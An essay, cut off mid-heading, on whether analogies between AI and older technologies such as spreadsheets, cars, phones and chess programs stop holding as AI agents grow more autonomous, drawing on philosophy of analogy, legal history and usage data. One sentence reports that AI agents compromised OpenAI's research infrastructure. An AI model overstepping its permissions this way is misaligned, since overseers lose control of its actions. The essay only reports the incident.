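# Whether analogies between AI and past technologies expire as AI becomes more autonomous and capable

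## What would it mean for an analogy about AI to expire?

An argument by analogy takes a conclusion about a familiar case and applies it to a less familiar one that resembles it. People often argue about artificial intelligence this way because AI is new and they already know electricity, aircraft, cash machines and office software. For example, someone might argue that because people catch the errors in their spreadsheets, they will also catch the errors of an AI assistant, which is another piece of office software.

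In philosophers' terms, the spreadsheet is the source of this argument and the AI assistant is its target. Both run on the user's own screen, turn an input into an answer within seconds and are sometimes wrong, and in both cases a person puts their name to the result. Even if the premise about spreadsheets is true, which is an empirical question and open to doubt, the conclusion about AI could be false. The conclusion needs further support, which is called the argument's warrant. An analogy expires when its warrant no longer holds, so we need to know what the warrant consists of.

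### Why resemblance is not enough

The traditional answer is resemblance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance adds some probability to the conclusion unless one knows it to be irrelevant. On this view, the spreadsheet argument improves as the list of shared features grows. Both products have a help menu and a monthly bill, for example. Mill would reasonably exclude those features as irrelevant, but the argument then depends on separating relevant features from irrelevant ones, which can't be done by counting them.

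The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical structure as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science writing in the 1960s, set out an analogy as a table with a column for each case. Similarities between the cases run across the table, and relations within each case run down it. She wanted the similarities to be observable and the relations to be causal. She also ruled out any analogy where the target was known to lack something essential to the source. For instance, physicists had modelled the conduction of heat on the flow of a fluid. Hesse held that this comparison became unacceptable once physicists discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, does not keep its quantity as it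 moves.

Paul Bartha's "articulation model", from 2010, starts with the source column, where whoever offers the analogy must state how the shared features are connected to the further feature they want to carry over. There must then be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it. For the spreadsheet, the connection might be that users catch errors because a person who knows roughly what the figure ought to be looks at it before anyone acts on it. The help menu plays no part in that connection, so it can be ignored. The remaining question is about how offices work, which someone could investigate by observing them.

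A closer resemblance can even make for a weaker analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of arguing that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars is very cold today, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was probably warmer. But cold makes life less likely, so the analogy supports life on ancient Mars better than life on Mars now.

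### A fact in place of a rule

The philosopher of science John Norton argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that no universal rule separates good inductive inferences from bad ones. An inference is inductive if its conclusion goes beyond its premises, and analogy is one kind of induction. Deduction does have universal rules. If all winters are snowy, then some winters are snowy, and we can see this without knowing anything about weather. In induction, however, two inferences can have exactly the same form and differ in quality. "Some men are mortal, so all men are mortal" looks like a good inference, while "some men are Greeks, so all men are Greeks" is a bad one. The difference comes from biology, because members of a species generally share mortality but not nationality.

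Norton argues that "all induction is local". For any pattern of inductive inference, one can describe a world in which it fails, so anyone who uses the pattern assumes that the actual world is not like that, at least in the region that matters. If this factual assumption is true, it justifies the inference without a further rule, which would itself work only in some worlds. No single fact could justify every inductive inference. Mill proposed the uniformity of nature, but nature is not uniform in most respects, and the claim that it is uniform in some respects is too vague to use.

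His most useful example here is Galileo, who reported mountains on the Moon in 1610. Galileo could not see the mountains directly, but he saw that the boundary between the bright and dark parts of the waxing Moon was ragged. Bright points also appeared in the dark part ahead of the boundary, grew, and joined the advancing light. On Earth, the rising sun lights the peaks while the plains are still in shadow, so Galileo concluded that the Moon has peaks too.

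This looks like an argument from resemblance. In Norton's chapter on analogy the work falls to something else, which he calls the fact of analogy: the moving dark patches on the Moon are shadows, and they form as shadows form on Earth, where an obstacle blocks straight rays of sunlight. Given that fact, the rest is geometry. A ray that grazes the Moon at the boundary of the light travels on in a straight line while the surface curves away beneath it. Anything the ray strikes further along must stand above the surface. Let R be the Moon's radius and d the distance along the ray from the boundary to the bright point. Pythagoras's theorem gives the height of the peak:

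h = √(R² + d²) − R

Galileo saw some peaks light up at more than a twentieth of the Moon's diameter from the boundary between light and dark. That distance is about a tenth of the Moon's radius, which makes the peaks' height about half of one percent of the radius, or a few miles. Galileo estimated that the highest mountain was four miles high.

Galileo's argument hardly depends on the Earth, which was a handy example of an uneven body turning under light from one side. Norton points out that Galileo could have used a person turning their head in a room with one lantern, since the tip of the nose catches the light before the rest of the face.

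Galileo's argument could go wrong only in its claim about shadows, which he inferred from the way the patches moved. Another mechanism might have produced the same movement. He himself conjectured that a substance denser than the surrounding ether covers the Moon and affects the passage of light. Such a layer could in principle have produced the bright points as a mirage, and he had to assume that it didn't. Testing his argument required learning more about the Moon, and a finer theory of analogy would not have helped. The argument for water on the Moon fits Mill's pattern just as well as the argument for mountains does, since the Moon's "seas" look like seas on Earth, but they never held any water.

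Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, agrees that no universal rule exists and says he never meant to offer one. But he objects that the fact of analogy is often the conclusion of an inference, so it cannot also be the basis for it. For example, nineteenth-century physicists compared the light given off by atoms to the notes of tuning forks without knowing of any common mechanism. They hoped to find one, but quantum theory later showed that none existed.

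I​n the AI case the complaint has some force. Someone who uses the spreadsheet to argue that people *will* check AI output cannot also take it as the warrant that people check AI output. They have to go further back, perhaps to the fact that whoever answers for a number has the time and the knowledge to check it. But for the question of expiry the quarrel matters less than it might seem. Norton needs a fact that is true of the target, and Bartha needs the absence of a critical difference. Both are states of the world, and both can change. (There is also a worry that each warranting fact needs a warranting fact of its own, but that threatens new analogies and old ones alike.)

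### How far a warrant reaches

When a fact justifies an inference by analogy, the inference is justified only where that fact holds. The Reynolds analogy, which Norton also describes, is an example from engineering. Engineers use it to estimate how fast hot gas in a tube loses heat to the walls, which is hard to measure, from friction, which is much easier to measure. The relation f/8 = St links a number for friction, f, to a number for heat transfer, St. The usual justification is that eddies in a turbulent flow carry both momentum and heat to the wall. The relation is only approximate for gases in turbulent flow, and it fails for liquids and for smooth flow of any kind. If an engineer slows the gas until the eddies disappear, the inference is no longer justified, even though the tube and the gas are the same.

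A warrant can also support one conclusion but not a closely related one. Physicists in the 1930s compared the atomic nucleus to a drop of liquid. The comparison gave a good estimate of the point at which a nucleus becomes unstable and splits, but poor estimates of the nucleus's energy levels. Strictly, then, "expire" applies to an argument based on a comparison, and the comparison itself may still be useful for something else.

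Time matters in the same way as the speed of the gas. Norton imagines a place where every past winter has brought snow. That record is a good reason to expect snow next winter while the climate is stable, but not if the climate is warming. His technological example is the inference, from the people we know of, that everybody was born of a mother. The inference is safe now, but Norton observes that it becomes a fallacy if scientists learn to make people in a test tube from synthetic DNA, even though its form stays the same.

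Analogies between AI and older technologies depend on background facts that are true of the old technology and supposedly true of AI as well. Three common ones are tool-like use, human review and slow adoption. In tool-like use, the system waits for a request, returns an answer and stops. Human review means that a person checks what the system produces and can stop or correct it. Adoption is slow when organizations take years to bring the technology in because they have to rearrange their work around it. A background fact lapses when it stops being true of AI, and any analogy that needed it is then no longer justified.

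The spreadsheet argument depends on people using AI as a tool and reviewing its output. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps and chooses its own actions, might read an invoice, book the payment and write to the supplier without anyone checking the figures. Slow adoption barely matters to this argument, which is about a single user, but it matters a great deal to the argument that workers will have time to adjust to AI, which is based on the slow spread of electricity.

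Norton's view also implies that an analogy will usually expire in some settings but not others. Human review could lapse at a software firm but continue at a hospital, and the spreadsheet argument would then hold only at the hospital.

### Three meanings of "expired"

People who call an analogy out of date can mean different things. The simplest is that a background fact has changed. Suppose an office's staff read every draft an AI assistant produced in its first year, but two years later there were so many drafts that they read only one in ten. The argument that users would catch the assistant's errors was sound in the first year and doesn't need correcting, but it no longer applies.

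Sometimes, though, only people's knowledge has changed. Around 1800 the French mineralogist René Just Haüy proposed that every crystalline substance has a single characteristic form. A chemist who accepted this theory could deduce the form of every sample of a salt from one good sample. Mineralogists then collected counterexamples such as carbon, which crystallizes both as graphite and as diamond. Haüy's principle had been false all along. Norton accordingly separates whether an inference is good, which depends on the facts, from whether anyone knows that it is good. His *Large Scale Induction* makes the related point that inductive support holds between propositions, regardless of what anyone believes.

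By that standard, an analogy that rests on a false background fact hasn't expired, because it never had a warrant to lose. This is also worse in practice than expiry. If the office discovers that its staff approved the assistant's drafts unread from the first week, then its old conclusions are as suspect as its new ones, and so is every decision that relied on them. Sometimes the analogy can be repaired with a weaker background claim. Chemists fell back on the claim that a substance *generally* has one form. Together with radium's known chemical likeness to barium, that was enough for Marie Curie to generalize about radium chloride from a few specks. The office might likewise find that its staff do read the drafts that involve money.

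The remaining possibility is that the word "AI" has come to refer to different systems. Haüy had a similar problem with a mineral called heavy spar. Samples from Sicily and Derbyshire split at angles that differed by three and a half degrees, which his theory could not explain. The name covered two substances, barium sulphate and strontium sulphate. Similarly, "AI" might mostly bring to mind a chat assistant that drafts text for a person to read, and a few years later bring to mind agents that book payments. "Users catch AI's errors" can then go from true to false even though users of chat assistants still catch errors as they did before.

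An analogy about AI may stop holding because a term in it now refers to different systems, or because a fact it relied on has changed. A rough way to tell which is to return the old system to its original setting and see whether its users still catch its errors. If they do, only the term's meaning has changed, but if they have lost the habit of reading the output, the fact has changed too. Both probably happen together fairly often, since people who get used to leaving agents alone may also grow careless with the chat assistant. If an argument named its systems, setting and date, readers could at least tell which of the two had happened.

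### A lost warrant and a false conclusion

The conclusion of an expired analogy may still be true. Norton distinguishes two ways an inductive inference can go wrong. In a stable climate, a bet on a snowy winter is reasonable even though it may lose, because dry winters happen now and then. In a warming climate, making that bet on the basis of the old record is a mistake even if it snows. Bartha also allows that a good analogical argument may have a false conclusion.

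Some invented numbers show how this might happen with AI. The conclusion most people care about is that the office catches most of the assistant's errors. At first the staff read 90 percent of the drafts and spot 80 percent of the errors in what they read, so they catch 72 percent of all errors. Later they read only 30 percent of the drafts and catch 24 percent of all errors. Human review has largely lapsed, so the spreadsheet argument no longer holds. But the office has meanwhile installed checking software that finds 60 percent of the errors the staff miss. That adds about 46 percent of all errors, so the staff and software together still catch roughly 70 percent.

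The conclusion is as true as before, or very nearly, but the spreadsheet analogy no longer gives anyone a reason to believe it. The reason is now that the checking software catches the assistant's errors. That could stop being true at a different time, for example when the assistant starts making a kind of error that the software was not built to find.

The same goes for people who are glad to see an analogy fail. Showing that AI agents are nothing like spreadsheets removes a reason to think users will catch the agents' errors, but it gives no reason to think users will miss them. That conclusion needs a fact about how people use these agents, which can also go out of date.

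## Have technology analogies expired before?

The best records of analogies expiring are in law reports, because a judge who declines to follow an old case has to explain why it no longer fits. Engineers and chess players have also seen analogies expire, but they left fewer records.

### Stagecoaches and cars

In 1842 an English court ruled against a mail-coach driver who had been injured when his coach broke down. He had sued the contractor who had agreed with the postmaster-general to keep the coach in repair, and he lost because he was not a party to that agreement. Under what became known as the privity rule, a supplier owes a duty of care only to whoever made the contract with them. New York's courts followed the rule but made exceptions for things that were dangerous in themselves, such as a poison that a dealer had labelled as dandelion extract.

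Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer. A wheel made of defective wood crumbled, and he was thrown from the car. Buick had bought the wheel from another firm without testing it, and argued that it owed a duty only to the dealer. New York's highest court rejected that argument in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916), with Cardozo writing the opinion.

The privity rule, which protected only a product's direct buyer, is reasonable if a badly made product is unlikely to hurt anyone else. A federal judge had written in 1903 that someone who builds a bridge or a car can't ordinarily foresee injury to anyone but the owner. Cardozo thought such injury almost inevitable with the Buick, which could do fifty miles an hour, had seats for three, and went to a dealer who would sell it on. The dealer was about the only person who could be expected not to ride in it, yet Buick wanted the law to protect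 only him. Cardozo wrote that precedents from the days of stagecoaches no longer fitted because, although the principle about danger stays the same, "the things subject to the principle do change".

Chief Judge Willard Bartlett pointed out in his dissent that MacPherson's car was going eight miles an hour, a speed at which a bad wheel is no more dangerous on a car than on a carriage. But when a manufacturer decides whether to test a wheel, it hasn't yet sold the car and doesn't know how fast anyone will drive it.

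It is less clear that the old rule was ever well founded. Cardozo declined to say whether injury to outsiders had always been as unlikely as the older cases assumed. The man hurt in 1842 was the coach's driver, and the contractor must have known that somebody other than the postmaster-general would be driving. So this may partly be a case where the background assumption was false from the start. Cardozo also presented his ruling as a further extension of the poison exception, which New York's courts had already applied to a scaffold and a coffee urn. By contrast, *One Step Forward Two Steps Back* (2026), a law review article on the same courts, calls the ruling a "startling abandonment" of privity.

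Either way, recognition came late, since Americans had been buying cars for about twenty years by 1916. Just a year earlier, in 1915, a federal judge had called stagecoach rules archaic for cars, but he was outvoted.

### Pockets and phones

When American police arrest someone, they may search that person without a warrant. The usual reasons are that the suspect might reach for a weapon or destroy evidence, but in 1973 the Supreme Court applied the rule even to a crumpled cigarette packet in a man's pocket. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the government argued that searching the data on a phone was no different from searching a wallet or purse. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that this was like equating a horse ride with a flight to the moon because both get you from one place to another (Overlawyered, *Riley's best line*, 2014).

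Not much fits in a pocket, but Roberts noted that the best-selling smartphone came with 16 gigabytes of storage, enough for millions of pages of text or thousands of pictures. Someone who carried all that on paper would need a trunk, and the Court already required a warrant to search a trunk. The kinds of data also mattered. A phone might hold months of messages, a record of where its owner had been, and internet searches about the symptoms of an illness. The original reasons for the search also applied only weakly to phones. According to Justia's summary of *Riley v. California* (2014), data can't be used as a weapon against an officer, and the Court saw little sign that suspects' phones were commonly being wiped remotely.

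The iPhone had gone on sale seven years earlier, and courts had since disagreed. California's supreme court allowed searches of this kind in 2011, while a federal appeals court ruled against one in the companion case, *United States v. Wurie*. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the federal ruling (SCOTUSblog, *United States v. Wurie*, 2014). Brima Wurie's old flip phone held far less than a smartphone, so like MacPherson's car at eight miles an hour, it still fit the old comparison fairly well. But the Court wanted one rule for all phones and did not specify how much storage makes a phone different from a pocket.

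### Faster clocks

Forecasts of computer speed extrapolated from one generation of chips to the next, and like analogies, they needed justification. A processor's clock speed, the number of cycles it runs each second, rose for decades for reasons engineers understood.

The explanation came from a 1974 paper by Robert Dennard and colleagues, and the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) sets out the arithmetic. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor κ, typically 1.4, and lower its voltage by the same factor. Then κ² times as many transistors fit in the same area, and each can switch κ times as often. The energy used per switch depends on the capacitance, which falls by κ, and on the square of the voltage, which falls by κ². So that energy falls by κ³, and the power used per unit of area changes by

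κ² × κ × 1/κ³ = 1

In other words, the new chip has twice as many transistors, runs 1.4 times as fast and gives off no more heat. This is called Dennard scaling. But if the voltage stays the same, the energy per switch falls only by a factor of κ. If engineers keep raising the clock speed as before, power per unit of area then rises by a factor of κ², so it doubles with every generation.

Voltage did nearly stop falling. A transistor is a switch, and an energy barrier holds back the current when it is off. Lowering the supply voltage slows the switch unless the barrier is lowered too. But the electrons' thermal energy depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size, so a few always get over the barrier. This leak grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts the barrier is lowered. It was too small to matter when barriers were around 800 millivolts, but by the "90-nanometre" chips of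 about 2004 it was affecting the power consumption of the whole chip.

Horowitz, Alon and colleagues point out in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that Dennard had noted this limit in the 1974 paper itself. People still made bold forecasts. Gelsinger's *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001), a conference paper from Intel, warned that existing trends would lead to impossible power consumption and that "business as usual" would not work, yet it predicted clock speeds of 20 to 30 gigahertz (GHz) by 2010. Gelsinger had some reason for optimism, since Intel's 1989 prediction of processors over 250 megahertz for the year 2000 had turned out to be far too low. The chip industry's shared roadmap was more modest, but it still forecast 5.2 GHz for 2005 and 6.7 GHz for 2007, according to Kahng's *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002).

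Processor clock speeds flattened out in early 2003. Sutter's *The Free Lunch Is Over* (2004) estimated that the earlier trend would have produced a 10 GHz chip by early 2005. Intel's fastest chip ran at 3.6 GHz in 2004, when Silicon Semiconductor's *Intel stops the clock race* (2004) reported that the company had given up on a 4 GHz Pentium. Sutter wrote that growth had stalled two years earlier and that most people had only just started to notice. The 2007 edition of the semiconductor industry's roadmap, hosted by the Semiconductor Industry Association (2018), cut expected growth from about 17 percent a year to 8 percent but still projected 14.3 GHz by 2022. Intel's fastest desktop chip that year peaked below 6 GHz.

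Intel's engineers could have seen from their own chips that power per unit of area had not been constant even while the forecast held. Horowitz and colleagues found that designers had been doubling clock speeds with each generation, when smaller transistors alone would have given them about 1.4 times, and that power density had risen thirtyfold. The forecast kept coming true for years after its supposed justification had begun to fail, because chips could get hotter until they neared the roughly 130 watts that the National Research Council gives as the limit for air cooling.

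This also makes the lapse hard to date. Horowitz and colleagues place the slowdown in voltage scaling at the 130-nanometre generation, or one generation earlier for the fastest processors. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) puts the end in 2007. The number of transistors on a chip kept rising as forecast, and manufacturers used the extra ones to put several processors on one chip. But people could no longer expect an old program to speed up by itself on a new computer.

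### Chess teams

In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of humans and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three ordinary computers. They finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers, and ahead of Hydra, a machine built for chess. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, concluded in a 2010 essay in the *New York Review of Books* that a weak player with a machine and a good way of working could beat a strong computer alone.

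Tyler Cowen's *Average Is Over* (2013) and other books about work then used freestyle chess as a model for human jobs. If people and computers together beat computers alone at chess, perhaps the same would hold in offices and hospitals. Even in chess, this required programs that made mistakes a person could spot, or at least disagreed in ways a person could sort out. That was true in 2005, when Cramton and Stephen were good at knowing which program to trust in which position.

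Later evidence on whether people can still help chess programs is patchy. The writer Kevin Kelly reported that in a 2014 freestyle event, human-computer teams won 53 games and programs playing alone won 42. These totals mean little without the number of games each side played. In 2017 AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself, beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. The match shows how fast programs were improving, but it didn't directly test whether a person could have helped.

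Correspondence chess comes closer to a test of the human contribution, since its main federation allows players to use programs and gives them days for each move. Nearly all top-level games are now drawn. A patient human may still find a better plan now and then, but the opponent's program will usually hold the draw, so the results can't show whether this happens. In faster games, a person who overrules the program probably makes things worse. I think the human contribution shrank until it was too small to detect, but I can't say when, because nobody ran the same tournament every year.

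### The law of the horse

People don't always agree that an analogy has expired. In 1996 the American judge Frank Easterbrook told a conference on internet law that the subject made no more sense than "the law of the horse". Courts decide many cases about horses, including sales, kicks and veterinary bills, but he argued that a student who wants to understand them should study the general law of contracts and injuries. He thought the same was true of the internet. He also said that lawyers' beliefs about computers, and their predictions about new technology, were likely to be false, and that this was a reason not to hurry to make special rules.

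Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, replied in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1999. One of his examples was the sale of pornography to children. A shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child, but the operator of a website at that time could not see who was buying. The law against selling to children had always depended on the seller being able to tell, though nobody had needed to say so. Lessig argued more broadly that software controls what people can do online, much as laws and prices do, so lawyers would have to study how it is built.

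Easterbrook and Lessig were partly answering different questions. Easterbrook asked whether the general principles still held, and for contracts they mostly did. Courts handled online sales without inventing a new idea of what a promise is. Lessig found that one particular rule had depended on a background fact that was no longer true. They can both be right, given Cardozo's distinction between a principle and the things subject to it. Lawmakers also wrote some new rules. For instance, a 1996 American statute says that websites generally should not be treated as the publishers of what their users post, so the comparison with a newspaper no longer settles those cases.

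A fact that an analogy depends on can also become true again. Many American states now require pornographic websites to check their visitors' ages, and the Supreme Court upheld the Texas law in 2025. If the checks work, the seller can again tell who is a child, and the comparison with a shop becomes somewhat stronger.

### A premature declaration

Investors in the late 1990s made the opposite error. Investors had traditionally valued a company by the profits they expected it to make. Many internet companies had no profits, and some analysts said that the old measures no longer applied and that investors should count website visitors instead. In *Dow 36,000* (1999), James Glassman and Kevin Hassett made a more careful argument about shares in general. They said shares had been no riskier than bonds over long periods, so investors should stop demanding a higher return on them. This implied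 that the Dow Jones index, then a little above 10,000, should be at 36,000. They thought it might get there within a few years, but it took until 2021.

The Nasdaq index, which contained many of the internet companies, lost 78 percent of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. The crash doesn't prove that the old rule of valuing companies by their profits was right, since prices can also fall for bad reasons. The better argument is that the fact behind the rule had not changed. Shareholders still had to be paid out of profits eventually, and visitors who never bought anything didn't pay them. However, a promising company could now lose money for longer before it made a profit. Amazon's shares fell by more than 90 percent in the crash, but it later became one of the most valuable companies in the world. The enthusiasts had noticed something real about a few companies and wrongly applied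 it to how all companies should be valued.

### Slow changes and late notice

Cars, phones, transistors and chess programs all changed gradually. The law seemed to change overnight because a court has to rule one way or the other, while no single decision marked the change in chip design or chess. A sudden announcement that an analogy no longer holds is therefore little evidence of how suddenly the facts changed.

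Some of the background facts could be measured well in advance. Leakage is the best example, but a discouraging one, because a fact can be measured precisely without anyone knowing when it will stop being true. According to a forum post titled *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a 1995 paper that Dennard co-wrote predicted that leakage would stay fairly unproblematic up to 2004, which is about when the trouble became obvious. The post says the forecasts were wrong because engineers knew about the limits but not whether somebody would find a way around them.

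The other cases are less clear-cut. A phone's storage capacity is known, but no particular capacity marks the point where the phone stops being like a pocket. Regular matches between human-computer chess teams and programs playing alone could have directly tested whether the human partner added value. Whether a carmaker should foresee an injury is a matter of judgment, and judges disagreed about it even though they all knew how fast cars could go.

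We can't infer from these cases how often analogies expire, because they were chosen for being famous, and they are famous largely because something changed. Suppose ten well-known technology analogies have expired. That is half if people relied on twenty analogies and one in two hundred if they relied on two thousand, but the ten stories would be the same either way. People rarely write histories of analogies that keep working. They also don't write histories of most premature announcements that an old rule is dead, unless many people lose money.

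## Is AI still used as a tool that waits for instructions?

People use chat assistants much as they use spreadsheets, but they also use AI agents that run programs, send messages and check an inbox every morning. Whether people still use these agents like tools depends on four things that can change independently.

A person may start each task, or a schedule that someone set up months ago may start it. The system may then work for seconds or for hours without further input. It may have to ask permission for every action or for none. It may only return text, or it may change something outside the conversation, such as a file, a booking or a bank balance. A spreadsheet is tool-like in all four respects, while many AI products are mixed. A program that summarises the news each night starts without a request but changes nothing. A coding assistant may ask its user before each edit, yet it alters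 files that a business depends on.

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, proposes classifying AI products by reading the code that connects a model to its tools and scoring how much impact the system can have and how much oversight it is under. This shows what a system is set up to do. But users change settings and fall into habits, so evidence about actual use has to come from logs, and AI companies hold most of those.

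### What a time horizon measures

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. People often cite time horizons as a measure of how long AI can work alone, but METR, the nonprofit that produces them, rejects that reading. A model is usually several times faster than the human on tasks it completes, so a two-hour task might take it twenty minutes.

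To time the tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to finish them as quickly as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an expert's estimate where METR has no reliable times. METR then runs the model on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. If t is the length of a task and h is the model's 50 percent horizon, the curve has the form

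chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half whatever b is. Suppose h is two hours. If b is 1, the model succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of 30 minutes. If b is 0.5, it manages that only on tasks of seven and a half minutes. Two models with the same horizon can therefore differ a lot in what a user could safely hand over and forget about.

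"Half the time" is an average across tasks, and the success rate on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

Time horizons have grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of seven months since 2019, possibly shortening to four months in 2024. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give the latest estimate, about 3.6 months, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving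 rapidly*. They found that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

The estimated doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10 percent. But a systematic error in those times as large as the variation in how fast people work would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The longest horizons are particularly uncertain. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that METR's task set at the time had few very long tasks, and the model could already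 do nearly everything in it.

It is also unclear how much harder longer tasks are for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. It was therefore much easier for AI to progress from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in length.

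### From test tasks to real work

METR's main tasks mostly involve software and have clear instructions and a result that a program can check. The human testers don't know the project beforehand, so they resemble a new contractor more than an experienced employee. METR says that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when someone judges the whole result instead of running automatic tests. The November update added some open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of those evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

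OpenAI has published figures on its researchers' own work, which is messier. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He compares the length of tasks that the same models can complete with 80 percent success. The benchmark figure was 33 times OpenAI's internal one, which his numbers imply was only about 12 minutes.

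The figures of twelve minutes and 46 percent are compatible if success falls slowly as tasks get longer, as it does above when b is 0.5. These agents often finish an afternoon's work but also often fail at short tasks. Naam's factor of 33 is less certain. He converted the benchmark horizons from a general index of benchmark scores because METR had not measured them, and he discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible.

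Knowing exactly what models can do would not tell us whether people use them as tools. Suppose a model could work alone for a week, but its user asks it one question at a time and reads each answer. The comparison with a spreadsheet fits that use well, but it would fit badly if the same user left a much weaker program to pay invoices overnight. Capability limits how much work people can hand over successfully, but we can't predict when they will hand it over from how quickly models' task horizons double.

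### How long people let it run

The most direct evidence comes from logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long each turn lasted, from when the agent starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, but the longest turns grew longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling back somewhat.

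At the time, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people nearly five hours. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 45 seconds, because it measures human working time and the 45 seconds measures how long the machine ran. A short turn may also just mean that the model is fast. Anthropic's better argument is that the longest turns grew smoothly, without a jump at each new model release. It infers that users were gradually giving existing models more freedom, and that models could handle more than users allowed. This is only moderately strong evidence, because the figures are seven-day averages and people may take a while to change how they use a new model.

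When Anthropic's own staff used Claude Code, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

A comparison between products better separates how people use AI from what it can do. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, distinguishes collaborating with Claude from delegating to it. Someone who delegates may still be using Claude as a tool, for example by pasting in a letter and asking for a translation. The June edition of the Index is more informative because it rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Translation scores near the bottom of this scale, and building an app scores near the top.

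In that edition, Anthropic (2026) found that 26 of 31 kinds of output involved more AI autonomy when people made them with Claude Code than when they used chat or Cowork, a product for delegating office work. The average difference was 0.37 points. About two-thirds of it came from people delegating more of the work on the same tasks, and the rest came from people doing different tasks. The median conversation that produced a blog post in chat or Cowork took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Model choice doesn't fully explain the difference. Claude Code users choose the most capable model more often, but Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher among sessions that used the middle-sized Sonnet model. Part of the remaining difference may exist because people who write blog posts in a coding tool differ from those who write them in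 chat or Cowork.

People who use agents heavily still steer them. OpenAI's September account of its internal work, *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. In Anthropic staff sessions, agents spent 80 percent of the elapsed time waiting for a person, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*. These agents do wait for instructions, but usually because the person is busy, often with other agents, and not because nobody needs them, as with an idle spreadsheet.

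### Acting without asking

Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action. Anthropic found that newer users turned this requirement off completely in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. These figures don't measure whether users still watch what the agent does. An earlier study of Anthropic's engineers, *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, found that the average number of consecutive actions the agent took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2 in six months.

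Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls made through its API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. A tool call is a single action, such as running code or sending a message. Claude classified 73 percent of the calls as having some human involvement. The share was 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for the most complex.

The 73 percent figure probably overstates how often people steer agents, because in Anthropic's checks Claude sometimes identified a human where there was none and rarely made the opposite mistake. But a customer's staff might review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The sample also counts actions instead of agents. If nine agents each make ten calls with a person involved and a tenth makes 910 calls alone, 91 percent of the calls involve no human, even though nine of the ten agents are supervised.

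Permission settings also show only what people allowed an agent to do, and an agent can act more independently than that. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training.

Anthropic judged only 0.8 percent of the actions in the API sample to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 of the sampled calls, and the total number of calls is far larger. Some of the riskier actions may have been simulations, since Anthropic can't tell whether a financial trade that Claude ordered ever took place. Reversible actions can also depart from the tool-like pattern. An agent that edits a company's files changes something outside the conversation, even if someone can restore the files.

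### Starting without a request

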